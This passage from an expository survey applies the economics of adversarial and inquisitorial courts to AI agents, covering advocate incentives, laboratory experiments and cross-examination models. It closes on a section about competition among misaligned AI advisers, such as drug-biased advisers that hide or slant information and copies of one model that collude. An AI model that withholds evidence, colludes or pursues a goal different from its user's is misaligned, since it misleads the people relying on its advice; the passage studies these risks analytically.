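Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of error for a real model on such ledgers and used the measurements to predict that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to win at a length of 10. The chain did win at lengths of 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They tested nothing shorter than 20, so the runs don't show the length at which the chain starts to win.

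The model also covers agents that work on the same question in parallel, as in the MMLU-Pro test. Extra answers help if the copies make different mistakes, but if they make the same ones, a single agent that thinks for longer can do better.

Each of these tests has one right answer, and every agent is trying to find it. The agents have no reason to bluff or hold out, and nobody has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. The results are relevant to single-objective agents mainly because each agent could work with a shorter text that covers only its own goal. But each agent would still have to tell the others how much a concession would set back its goal, and any information lost in those messages could make the compromise worse.

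None of these studies compares a group of language-model agents, each with one objective, to a single model that has all the objectives and the same computing budget as the group. Anantaprayoon and colleagues studied agents with conflicting aims but didn't equalize the computing budgets. Tran and Kiela did equalize them, but their agents' aims didn't conflict. The cat-feeding experiment compared the two designs directly, with equal training experience, but its policies bid instead of negotiating. The chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues would suit a direct test. Experimenters could give one model all three players' values and as many tokens as three negotiators use together, then compare each player's gain under the two designs with the best possible result.

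## Why rival advocates may gather more evidence

Advocates who argue before a judge don't have to agree with each other, so they avoid the delays and failed deals of negotiation. The case for using them is that finding evidence takes work, and an agent that is rewarded when one side wins may search harder than one responsible for both sides.

Economists developed this argument mainly to compare adversarial courts, where the opposing parties gather the evidence, with inquisitorial courts, where the judge directs the search.

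### Paying for decisions

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Advocates*. In the delivery fleet example, a dispatcher can speed up the timetable, slow it down or leave it alone. There may be evidence for going faster, such as customers lost to late deliveries, and evidence for going slower, such as wasted fuel. Searching for one side's evidence costs the searcher K and succeeds with probability x. If evidence turns up for only one side, the dispatcher changes the timetable in that direction. The timetable stays the same if nobody finds anything, or if evidence turns up for both sides and cancels out.

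The crucial assumption is that pay can depend only on the decision. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), which extends the model, justifies this on the grounds that decisions are easier to verify than information. The dispatcher can see the evidence but can't write an enforceable contract about it. Pay also can't be negative.

Suppose a speed advocate and an energy advocate each search for their own side, and each gets a prize w if the decision goes its way. An advocate wins only if it finds evidence and its rival doesn't, which has probability x(1 − x). Searching is therefore worthwhile if

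w·x(1 − x) ≥ K

With x = 0.3 and K = 1, the prize has to be at least 1/0.21, or about 4.76. At that prize, an advocate's expected pay is 1, which just covers the cost of the search.

Suppose instead that one neutral investigator searches for both sides. Paying it for an unchanged timetable would reward it for doing nothing, so it gets a prize for any change. If it searches for one side only, it wins the prize 30% of the time. If it searches for both, it wins when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The second search costs 1 and adds only 12 percentage points to its chance of winning, so the prize has to be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.33. At that prize, its expected pay is 3.5 and its costs are 2, leaving a surplus of 1.5. The two advocates would have produced the same evidence for a total of 2.

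In general, the investigator needs a prize of K/[x(1 − 2x)]. The table shows the results for K = 1.

| Chance that a search succeeds (x) | Prize for each advocate | Prize for one investigator | Investigator's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 12.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 4.76 | 8.33 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 4.17 | 12.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | No prize is enough | – |

When searches rarely succeed, the two designs cost almost the same, because evidence for one side seldom cancels out evidence for the other. When a search succeeds half the time (x = 0.5), the investigator is equally likely to win the prize whether it searches for one side or both, so no prize makes the second search worthwhile.

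These figures apply when the investigator commits to both searches at the start. If it can finish one search before deciding whether to do the other, the problem arises at every value of x. Once it has found evidence for one side, it stops, because searching for evidence for the other side can only make it lose the prize.

An investigator that can hide evidence can also win the prize by showing the dispatcher only half of what it found. With x = 0.3, it has this opportunity 9% of the time, when it finds evidence for both sides. An advocate can't do this, because its rival presents the other half. Palumbo (2004), in *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems*, calls this mutual monitoring. In Palumbo's model, mutual monitoring works better than either fining agents caught manipulating evidence or creating an agency to watch a neutral investigator.

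However, *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) points out that the single "neutral" investigator in Dewatripont and Tirole's model is not impartial, because it wants to move the decision away from the status quo. The model therefore doesn't cover an agent that wants the decision to be right.

### What a judge can learn from silence

Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found an advantage of adversarial procedures that doesn't depend on effort. Even if the arbitrator is as well informed as the two parties are on average, the arbitrator does better by listening to them than by investigating alone. Shin attributes this to the fact that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, while the arbitrator's own information has no such increasing returns.

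In a simple example, two parties are equally likely to be right. The plaintiff can prove the truth 80% of the time and the defendant 20%, but each stays silent if the truth would hurt it. If both are silent, the arbitrator should rule against the plaintiff, who would probably have had proof if the claim were true. The ruling is then correct 80% of the time when the plaintiff is right and always correct when the defendant is right, for an overall accuracy of 90%. Now consider an arbitrator who investigates alone and learns the truth half the time. If that arbitrator guesses in the remaining cases, the ruling is correct only 75% of the time.

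If both parties could prove the truth half the time, the adversarial procedure would also be right 75% of the time. Raising the plaintiff's chance from zero to 50% while the defendant's stays at 50% does not improve accuracy, but raising it from 50% to 100% makes every ruling correct. The advantage in this example therefore comes from unequal information, and it requires an arbitrator who knows which party is better informed and draws the right conclusion from a party's silence. Laboratory experiments could test whether real judges can do that.

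*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) models both the search for evidence and the choice to withhold it. Advocates search harder than a judge would, and the judge learns something when they disclose nothing. But advocates also hold back what they know, and when this problem is severe enough, the inquisitorial system is more accurate despite its weaker incentives to search.

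Kim's 2015 paper on expert witnesses provides a way to quantify this tradeoff. Suppose a judge initially gives the defendant a 60% chance of being right. An expert finds evidence half the time, and 80% of that evidence supports the party who is right. A correct decision is worth 1 to the judge, and winning is worth 1 to each party.

Hiring one expert raises the judge's chance of a correct decision from 60% to 70%, so the judge will pay up to 0.10. The plaintiff loses if neither side presents anything, but can win 22% of the time by hiring an expert, and so will pay up to 0.22. If an expert costs 0.15, the plaintiff hires one and the judge doesn't. The plaintiff will pay more because any favorable evidence helps their case, even if it is misleading, while the judge has to allow for evidence that points the wrong way.

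The adversarial system produces more evidence here, but the extra evidence costs more than it is worth. The plaintiff spends 0.15 to raise the decision's accuracy by 0.10. An advocate's willingness to search helps only if the judge was searching too little, for example because the judge ignored the harm a wrong decision does to others.

In this example, a single expert leads to equally accurate decisions whether the judge or the plaintiff hires them. A plaintiff who hides unfavorable evidence loses, just as they would if the judge saw it. With two experts, the decision is right 75.8% of the time if the judge hires both, compared with 70.8% if each party hires one and hides unfavorable evidence.

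### Extreme evidence or an average

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats the two procedures as ways to estimate a number, such as the damages a defendant owes. In the adversarial court, each party presents its most favorable piece of evidence, and the court bases its estimate on these two extremes. An idealized inquisitorial court averages all the evidence. The paper finds that neither procedure is always better.

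Suppose a court estimates a true value of 0.5 from ten pieces of evidence, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It could average all ten or take the midpoint between the largest and smallest. With n pieces, the variance, which here equals the average squared error, is 1/(12n) for the average (0.0083 when n = 10) and 1/[2(n + 1)(n + 2)] for the midpoint (0.0038). The midpoint has less than half the average squared error, although it uses only two pieces, because the largest and smallest usually fall close to the fixed limits.

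If the evidence follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, it has no fixed limits and its extremes are often outliers, so the midpoint's variance is about 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the average. The midpoint does even worse when the evidence is lopsided. With ten draws from an exponential distribution, where most values are small and a few are very large, the midpoint averages about 1.5 when the true mean is 1. A court that knew the shape of the distribution could correct for this, but a court that always chose the midpoint would favor the party on the side of the long tail.

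The midpoint's advantage in the first case also depends on both parties choosing from the same ten pieces. If each party sees only five, the midpoint of the plaintiff's highest and the defendant's lowest has a variance of 0.0099, which is higher than the variance of the average of all ten.

### The costs of rivalry

The legal economist Gordon Tullock criticized adversarial systems for duplicating work and producing too much misleading information. In the simplest version of the contest named after him, each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If two parties compete for a $100 prize, each does best to spend $25. Both then have a 50% chance of winning, the same as if they had each spent $1.

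Unequal stakes can also bias the result. Daughety (2015) describes trials that decide liability first and damages later. Suppose a defendant found liable would expect to pay $100,000 in damages, and the second stage would cost each party $20,000. Losing the first stage would cost the defendant $120,000, but winning it would be worth only $80,000 to the plaintiff. The defendant therefore searches harder for evidence, which skews the evidence in its favor.

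*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) reaches a more favorable conclusion about costs. In its model, the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice more cheaply than the inquisitorial one. Its weakness is that the parties' private wealth limits what they can spend, which can produce large inequalities. This is less of a problem for AI advocates, because a designer can give each one the same amount of compute.

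Cross-examination can discourage parties from gathering evidence, even though it helps expose those who withhold it. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a party that may have found a second, decisive piece of evidence and kept quiet about it. The opponent asks questions designed to suggest that this happened, which exposes some dishonest parties and discredits some honest ones. For a given body of evidence, this changes the direction of the error but not the total. But good evidence becomes less likely to win the case, so the parties have less reason to search. They gather less evidence, and decisions get worse.

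Letting a party's own lawyer question the party again after cross-examination reduces the error for a given body of evidence. Questions from the court can also reduce it. Some discouragement still remains, so the overall effect of cross-examination depends on how much the questions reveal.

Rival advocates can bias a decision even when all the evidence is already public. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models parties that offer competing interpretations of the same facts. If the court can always tell which interpretation is more likely, both parties offer the most likely one, because the opponent would beat anything more self-serving. If the court sometimes makes mistakes, exaggeration becomes worth the risk. When one party loses less credibility by exaggerating than the other, the decision is biased toward the party with the more extreme and less likely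 interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing interpretations or as the evidence accumulates.

### Taking turns

Advocates can search for evidence one after another. For example, spending ministries usually argue for larger budgets first, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Beniers and colleagues show why this order can save money.

Suppose evidence for each side exists with probability 0.6, and one period of searching finds existing evidence half the time. A first-period search succeeds with probability 0.3. If it fails, the evidence probably doesn't exist, and the chance of success in a second period falls to about 0.21. Each period of searching costs 1.

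Suppose both advocates search for two periods and the speed advocate finds evidence early. The energy advocate can no longer win, since the best it can do is cancel that evidence and keep the timetable unchanged. To keep it searching, the dispatcher has to offer a reward of about 4.67 for an unchanged timetable. The reward for winning then has to rise to about 9.33, or an advocate would prefer not to search and hope that nothing changes. With these rewards, an advocate earns something even when neither finds evidence, and each expects a surplus of about 2.97.

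If the speed advocate searches first, the dispatcher can set the energy advocate's prize after seeing the result. The dispatcher offers 3.33 for canceling the speed advocate's evidence, or for winning if there is none to cancel. The speed advocate's prize is still 4.76, and neither advocate keeps a surplus. But each advocate gets only one period to search, which lowers the chance of finding existing evidence from 75% to 50%. Giving each advocate two periods in turn restores the 75% chance and leaves each a surplus of only 0.40, but the dispatcher then waits four periods for a decision instead of two.

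The dispatcher can't get the same saving by letting both search at once and offering new prizes after the first period. Beniers and colleagues show that both advocates would then put off searching until the new offer. Hiring a third agent for the second period would solve this.

Taking turns can also avoid unnecessary searches. Suppose the dispatcher will keep the current timetable unless there is evidence for a faster one. The energy advocate then needs to search only if the speed advocate finds something. If x = 0.3 and each search takes one period, the expected total search time falls from 2 periods to 1.3.

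### When the evidence itself earns the reward

A designer of AI agents can often reward evidence directly, which Dewatripont and Tirole's dispatcher cannot do. If a program can check each piece of evidence, the designer can give one investigator a reward of K/x for every piece it finds. With x = 0.3 and K = 1, that is 3.33 per piece. Finding evidence for one side then no longer reduces the reward for finding evidence for the other, so the investigator searches for both. Its expected reward is 2, which equals its costs. Separate advocates would need the same reward per piece, so they would have no advantage.

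Longer searches don't restore the advantage. Beniers and colleagues note that an agent searching over several periods keeps some surplus even when it is rewarded for evidence, because the reward must be large enough to keep it searching after early failures. This applies equally to one investigator with two tasks and to two advocates with one task each.

Raising the prize from 4.76 to 8.33 is also easy with software, since extra reward costs no money. However, if the reward still depends only on the decision, neither larger nor negative rewards will make an investigator search both sides when it can stop after its first find, or when its searches succeed at least half the time. Its choice depends on the differences between the rewards for each decision, and no set of differences is enough in either case. This part of the argument for advocates applies to AI as much as to people.

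Rewarding agents for evidence is also difficult, because the designer must decide what counts. A program can easily check that a quotation appears in a document, but checking that the quotation matters is much harder. An agent rewarded for each document may submit many trivial ones. If the designer instead has a judge score evidence by its effect on the decision, the reward again depends on the decision.

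A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends Dewatripont and Tirole's approach to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision. It also finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as rival advocates. One plausible reason is that partisans already want to win, so they need less pay. This saving matters little for AI agents, because their wish to win comes from the designer's reward.

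Gromb and Martimort (2007), in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, let experts' pay depend on their reports and on what happens afterward. An expert studies a risky project and reports signals, each positive or negative. Nobody else can see the signals, so the expert could invent them. The principal goes ahead with the project only if every signal is positive, and otherwise never learns whether it would have succeeded.

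Suppose the project has a 40% chance of success, and each signal is right 80% of the time and costs 1 to gather. In this model, an expert who gathers one signal keeps a surplus of about 2.8, while an expert who gathers two keeps about 16.7. After a positive first signal, the expert risks losing the large payment for a successful project by gathering a second, which might contradict the first. The principal must therefore pay a lot for rejected projects, and even more for successful ones so that the expert doesn't reject everything.

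Hiring two experts to gather one signal each costs less than hiring one to gather both, because the principal can withhold payment unless an expert's report agrees with both the other report and the outcome. So there is still a case for dividing the work when rewards depend on outcomes, as long as nobody can check the signals themselves. However, the experts in this model are not advocates, since neither has a side and both earn more by reporting the truth.

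Collusion can reverse the result. If the experts can coordinate with each other and the principal can also bribe one of them to contradict the other, a single expert is better. If the principal can bribe but the experts can't coordinate, two experts are still better. If the experts can only coordinate their reports after seeing their signals, either arrangement can be better. A designer who fixes the rewards in code in advance can rule out the bribes, but coordination is a concern if both agents are copies of the same model. Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, is more optimistic about advocates who can talk beforehand. If misreporting is costly, "public advocacy" is the only arrangement in that model that gives everyone the payoffs they would get with complete information. But Vaccari's agents already know what the decision-maker needs to know, so the result is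 about honest reporting and doesn't show that advocates would search harder.

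## Experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

The case for rival advocates depends on the assumptions that people respond to rewards as the models predict and that judges draw the right conclusions from an advocate's silence. Since the early 1970s, psychologists, lawyers and economists have partly tested these assumptions in the laboratory, mostly with students playing lawyers, judges and litigants.

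### Searching for evidence and presenting it

In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's claim that hearing two opposed advocates weakens the influence of a judge's prior expectations. In their experiment, either two people presented the facts, one for each side, or one person presented everything. Decision makers' earlier biases had less effect on their verdicts when two people presented. The experiment varied only the presentation, so it doesn't show whether two people or one would have found more facts.

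A year later, in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, the same researchers (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a criminal case. Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down, and the only question was whether this was self-defense. Each student had five chances to buy facts, at prices that rose as they bought more, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

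Half the students were advocates, whose pay depended partly on the verdict. The experimenters told the other half, the neutral students, to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and said the verdict wouldn't affect their pay. The experimenters also controlled how many of the facts favored each side. The table shows the average number of facts students bought. For neutral students, "own side" just means one of the two parties.

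| Facts favoring own side | Advocates | Neutral students |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant, so the advocates searched harder only when they were losing. The neutral students had to pay for facts and earned nothing by finding them, yet in balanced cases they searched about as hard as the advocates. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, an investigator without a reward wouldn't search. The law students may have searched because they cared about doing the job properly, but a designer can't assume that a trained agent will care.

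Advocates passed on almost no evidence against their own side, while neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found. Lind and colleagues then combined the students into pairs to see what a judge would receive. Every arrangement produced between 18 and 20 different facts, but the balance differed. When the facts split 25–75 between the parties, two neutral students gave the judge the same split, and two advocates gave about 36–64.

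The extra searching accounts for this shift. When facing another advocate, students on the weaker side bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favorable. Students on the stronger side bought 17, about 13 of them favorable. If each side shows only its favorable facts, the split is about 35–65. If both sides had bought the same number of facts, the split would have stayed at 25–75.

Lind and colleagues see this as protection against an unlucky sample, since the first facts found may favor one side by chance. But if the sample was representative, the judge sees the weaker case as stronger than it is. Pairing one advocate with one neutral student instead tilted the evidence consistently toward the advocate's side, so that balanced evidence reached the judge as 60–40. An engineer who adds an advocate for safety to an otherwise neutral system should expect the same kind of tilt, which may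 be intended.

### Who knows about the damaging fact

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010; first appeared in 2000) reports the most direct comparison of the two procedures, a series of experiments that took several years. Each dispute had a "Mr. Right", who should win, a "Mr. Wrong", who should lose, and a hidden fact that would discredit Mr. Wrong. The referee stayed passive until the decision under the adversarial procedure but ran the inquiry under the inquisitorial one, where the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

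The experimenters also varied what Mr. Right knew. When only Mr. Wrong knew the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

A clue matters so much because it reduces the number of topics to search. Suppose the hidden fact concerns one of ten topics and there is time to ask about three. A questioner with no clue finds it 30% of the time, while one whose clue narrows the search to four topics finds it 75% of the time. A referee without the clue cannot close that gap by being more diligent.

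This doesn't explain why the referee did better when nobody had a clue, since Mr. Right and the referee then knew equally little. One possible reason is that an active referee can question both parties and compare their answers, while a passive one hears only what they choose to bring up.

In the delivery fleet, the energy agent might know that its slow timetable would break a contract with a hospital. If the speed agent doesn't know about the contract, it won't raise it, and the dispatcher's best chance of finding out is to question the energy agent directly. But if the speed agent has noticed that the hospital complains about late vans, it knows what to ask about and has a reason to keep asking.

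Courts create such clues by making parties exchange documents before trial. A designer of AI agents can do this more easily by letting each agent read part of the other's records, but could also give those records to the judge. Block and colleagues gave the clue to Mr. Right, so their second result compares an informed rival with a referee who had no clue. It does not show whether a rival would still do better if the referee were equally well informed.

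### When the fact stays hidden

Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, used part of the same data to study cases where the damaging fact never came out and the referee had to decide without it. Shin had predicted that adversarial decisions would be more accurate when one party is better informed, because the judge can hold that party's silence against it. In the experiments, however, inquisitorial referees decided more accurately, and the decision makers did not draw inferences in the way Shin's theory requires.

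That failure may be easier to fix in software than in people. If a designer knows how often each agent finds proof when it is right, a program can calculate what to infer from an agent's silence. Without those probabilities, an AI judge has the same problem as the referees.

Adversarial referees were also more inclined than inquisitorial ones to divide the stake equally. They did so because they hadn't learned the decisive fact. If one party deserves the whole stake, an equal split is always wrong by half of it. A middle course is often right for tradeoffs between objectives, but dividing a resource in half isn't the same as finding a good compromise. If a dispatcher gives half the vans to the speed agent and half to the energy agent, the result is (0.5, 0.5), while the Nash solution of (0.577, 0.667) is better for both agents.

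### Rival experts

Courts often rely on experts to interpret evidence, and in adversarial systems each side can hire its own. If both experts say whatever helps their client, jurors may learn little from either. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested this in the laboratory and found that competing experts told the truth more often than game theory predicts, and often enough for jurors to make better decisions. However, their *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009) found that competing testimony alone did not help unsophisticated jurors decide like sophisticated ones.

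Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari found that adding a second adviser with opposite interests did not improve decisions and left the advisers worse off. The advisers in their experiment knew the same facts and could misreport them at a cost to themselves. This was a demanding test of competition, because the decision maker already had one informed adviser and a rival who knows the same facts may have little to add. The Mr. Right with a clue, by contrast, could uncover something new.

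Partisanship can also distort evidence before it reaches the judge. *Adversarial Inquisitions* (Findley, 2012) reviews several examples. In one experiment, witnesses shifted their testimony toward the side of the simulated lawyer who had interviewed them. In another, warning prosecution witnesses about a hostile cross-examination made them more confident, especially when they were mistaken. Fingerprint analysts have also interpreted prints differently after hearing unrelated information about a suspect's guilt. An opposing advocate can't easily undo these distortions, which is a reason to keep the programs that collect measurements separate from the agents that argue about them.

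Concurrent testimony is a possible remedy for "adversarial allegiance", the bias of experts toward the side that hired them. Kovera describes the procedure in *Expert Evidence*. The judge tells the court where the experts agree, and the experts then testify together about their remaining disagreements and question each other. Kovera's group ran three studies, partly to test whether this reduces the bias, but was still analyzing the data.

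### Cross-examination

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Fluet and Lanzi point out that there has been no theory of how it works and little evidence that it does. In their model, for a given body of evidence, cross-examination only shifts mistakes from one side to the other, while redirect examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions, reduces them.

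Suppose 72 plaintiffs each show the court one document that supports their claim. Twelve of them are hiding a second document that proves them wrong. The other 60 have nothing else to show, and 48 of those 60 are in the right. The court can't tell the plaintiffs apart, and since two thirds of the 72 are in the right, it finds for all of them and makes 24 mistakes.

The defendants' lawyers now ask questions designed to suggest that a plaintiff is hiding something. The questions trip up 9 of the 12 plaintiffs who are hiding something, but also 15 of the 60 who aren't, including 12 who are in the right. So 12 of the plaintiffs who do badly are in the right and 12 are in the wrong. The court treats this as a tie and finds for the defendants, which corrects 12 mistakes but creates 12 new ones, leaving the total at 24.

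The balance is even because a defendant's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail the questioning, and can make the questions harsher until the court is only just willing to rule against those who fail. At that point, a ruling against them is as likely to be wrong as right.

Redirect examination gives the plaintiffs a chance to explain themselves. Suppose it clears 10 of the 15 honest plaintiffs and 3 of the 9 who were hiding something. Of the 10 honest plaintiffs cleared, 8 are in the right. The court now wrongly rejects 4 plaintiffs and wrongly accepts 17, which is 21 mistakes in total. The second round helps because honest plaintiffs can explain themselves more easily than dishonest ones.

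A plaintiff with one supporting document always wins if there is no cross-examination, wins 67% of the time with cross-examination alone, and wins 85% of the time if redirect follows. Redirect therefore restores part of the incentive to search.

Fluet and Lanzi also mention a proposal for American college hearings on sexual assault, in which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most informative ones. An AI system could use a similar filter to let advocates suggest questions but not select them just to make an honest report look suspicious.

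### Settlement and the cost of a trial

Most of these experiments begin with a dispute already in court. One with 234 students in Lausanne also covered what happens before trial. A doctor first decided whether to pay for careful treatment, which reduced the chance of harming a patient from 50% to 10%. A harmed patient sued for 100 points. In some rounds the two could settle. If they did not settle, each chose how much to spend on the trial, and the higher spender won.

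The deserving party (a careful doctor, or the patient of a careless one) received a head start of 20 points under the adversarial procedure and 70 under the inquisitorial one. The larger head start represented a judge who does more of the investigating.

| Result | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per party, settlement impossible | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Spending per party, after settlement failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
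| Disputes settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Average settlement, careful doctor | 58.1 | 37.6 |
| Average settlement, careless doctor | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Doctors who were careful, settlement impossible | 44.6% | 56.0% |

Deserving parties won more often under the inquisitorial procedure, but this result is partly built into the design. If both parties choose their spending optimally, the deserving party's head start alone raises its chance of winning from 52% to about 75%. In effect, the judge's investigation always favors the deserving party and is free. A real judge can be wrong, and the spending figures leave out the time (or computing, for an AI judge) that an inquiry takes.

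The experiment is more useful as evidence about the parties. When settlement was impossible, two litigants under the adversarial procedure spent an average of 106 points fighting over 100. The inquisitorial procedure saved 12.5 points per party, half of what theory predicted, because the student participants overspent under both procedures. Doctors also took care more often under the inquisitorial procedure, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the cost of care.

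Only 47.6% of disputes settled, although in theory all of them should, because the parties can share what they would have spent on the trial. On average, patients asked for 67.3 points and doctors offered 57.3. The experimenters suggest that the students found it hard to work out what a trial would be worth to them. If so, they were bargaining without a clear idea of their disagreement point.

The trial is the disagreement point here. Optimal players would spend 80 points between them at trial under the adversarial procedure, which leaves a wide range of deals that both prefer, but only 30 under the inquisitorial procedure. The more expensive trial led to more settlements, but those settlements reflected the merits less. Careless doctors paid 21 points more than careful ones under the adversarial procedure and 39 points more under the inquisitorial one. Even with more settlements, the parties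 spent more per dispute under the adversarial procedure, about 73 points compared with 58, counting settled disputes as free.

McCabe and Inglis (2007), in *Using Neuroeconomics Experiments to Study Tort Reform*, found a similar reluctance to settle. In 46% of the cases that went to court in their experiment, both parties had received offers better for them than the expected verdict. They suspect that people became emotionally attached to their positions as they made concessions. The parties were more likely to settle when both had more information about the case, and when a trial cost more.

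Their experiment also varied who paid for the trial. Lawyers who didn't bear the cost settled less often and for larger amounts, but on balance their clients were worse off. A single-objective agent can have the same fault. If the fleet's speed agent loses no reward while the vans wait for a timetable, it can hold out for a better deal even though the delay hurts the operator.

### Comparing real courts

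Outside the laboratory, the two procedures can be compared across countries, since English-speaking countries mostly use adversarial courts and continental Europe mostly uses inquisitorial ones. Zywicki reviews the arguments in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. Countries with adversarial courts have more lawyers and more lawsuits, and Zywicki has little doubt that resolving disputes costs more there. The extra cost would be justified if it produced enough accuracy, but Zywicki writes "We have no idea" about whether it does so in real courts.

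Tullock thought he could show by reasoning alone that European inquisitorial courts are more accurate than American adversarial ones. If each side provides 45% of the resources in an American case and the government provides 10%, then 55% of the effort goes toward the right answer and 45% toward the wrong one. If a European court provides 90% and each side 5%, the shares are 95% and 5%. These percentages are invented, and Tullock admitted that his belief in European accuracy was "not an estimate based on real data". The argument also assumes that anyone who looks can find the truth, which ignores the possibility that a party with a clue finds what a judge would miss.

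A court's accuracy is hard to measure because its mistakes usually stay unknown. According to Findley, DNA tests had cleared at least 278 people convicted of serious crimes in the United States by 2011. These cases prove that adversarial courts convict innocent people, but without a comparable count from inquisitorial courts, they don't show which system makes more mistakes. The systems are also hard to compare because countries differ in their use of juries, their rules of evidence and who pays the lawyers.

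Asking litigants doesn't solve the problem. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that people's views of how much truth and justice an adversarial procedure had produced depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their views of the inquisitorial procedure did not.

Procedure also varies within countries labeled adversarial or inquisitorial. Lind and colleagues describe German criminal courts as mixed, with a partisan defense lawyer and a prosecutor who is less of an advocate. An American trial can be called adversarial even when the defense investigates little. Findley cites a study of New York in which court-appointed defense lawyers investigated only 27% of their homicide cases. When one side doesn't investigate, the procedure lacks the rivalry that is supposed to make it work, so its failures aren't evidence against a contest between evenly matched sides.

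### What carries over to AI

AI designers can remove some of the problems that courts face, such as unequal budgets. Findley proposes that lawyers alternate between prosecution and defense and share in directing the investigation. This would require a new public office, but a program can easily switch sides between cases. Other findings may not apply to software. For instance, people may refuse good settlements because they are emotionally attached to a position.

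A more basic difference is that courts mostly establish facts and choose a winner. The experiments on hidden facts are relevant to factual questions, such as whether slower vans would break the hospital contract. But the fleet's two agents could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much speed to give up for a given energy saving, and so about where on the frontier to operate. Better evidence can show which timetables are possible and what each would achieve, but someone still has to choose between them, using the operator's preferences or a rule such as Nash's.

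Advocacy may even hide good compromises, because an agent rewarded only when the dispatcher rules for its side has no reason to mention a timetable that serves both objectives well. Settlement is a closer parallel to bargaining between agents, because the parties look for terms that both prefer to a ruling. But in the Lausanne experiment, the parties bargained only over a sum of money, so any gain for the patient was an equal loss for the doctor. Testing whether rival agents find good compromises would require a settlement experiment with goals like speed and energy, where one side can sometimes gain more than the other gives up.

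## AI advocates, AI judges and competition between misaligned agents

In the comparisons between one agent and several, each agent pursued something the user wanted, and the difficulty was balancing those goals. An agent can also be misaligned, which means its goal differs from the user's. This can happen because its maker has other interests or because training went wrong. Several misaligned agents may do less harm than one if their goals differ from the user's in different ways.

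### Opposite biases

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who takes advice from several misaligned agents. One of their examples is a doctor whose AI advisers each favor a different company's drugs. In a simple version, every patient needs either drug A or drug B, and the advisers can tell which but the doctor can't. The right drug is worth 0.7 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.3. Adviser A gains an extra 0.3 when the doctor prescribes drug A and loses 0.3 when the doctor chooses drug B. Adviser B has the opposite bias.

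| Outcome | Doctor | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs A, gets A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Patient needs A, gets B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Patient needs B, gets A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Patient needs B, gets B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each adviser prefers its own company's drug for every patient, but the average of the two advisers' scores equals the doctor's score in every row.

Suppose 60% of patients need drug A, and the doctor uses whichever adviser gives better results. If adviser A recommends drug A for everyone, the doctor averages 0.54. Adviser B can get the doctor to switch by always recommending the right drug. This raises the doctor's average to 0.70 and adviser B's from 0.24 to 0.64, while adviser A's falls from 0.84 to 0.76. The advisers' changes, +0.40 and −0.08, average 0.16, which equals the doctor's gain. Therefore, whenever honest advice would help the doctor,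 at least one adviser gains by offering it, so honest advice is the only stable outcome of the competition.

The general condition is that some weighted mix of the agents' utilities stays close to the user's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's utility, Uᵢ is agent i's, a is the user's action, and y is the state of the world, such as which drug the patient needs. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and the inequality must hold for every action in every state. In the doctor's case, the weights are ½ and ½ and the error ε is zero. When ε is above zero, the weighted mix can be off by up to ε for both the honest outcome and the actual one, so the user can lose up to 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned agent.

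### Three ways of taking advice

Collina and colleagues prove versions of this guarantee for three kinds of user. All three versions assume that the condition holds, that each agent fixes its way of answering in advance, and that no agent could do better for itself by changing its way of answering while the others keep theirs.

| What the user does | Further assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
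| Consults every agent and makes the best possible use of the answers | A perfectly aligned agent could show the user the best action | At most 2ε worse than a perfectly aligned agent |
| Consults every agent, reports honest estimates, and usually but not always picks the action that looks best | The user's information and the agents' overlap, so having one makes the other less useful | At most 2ε worse than having all the information, minus losses from estimation errors and imperfect choices |
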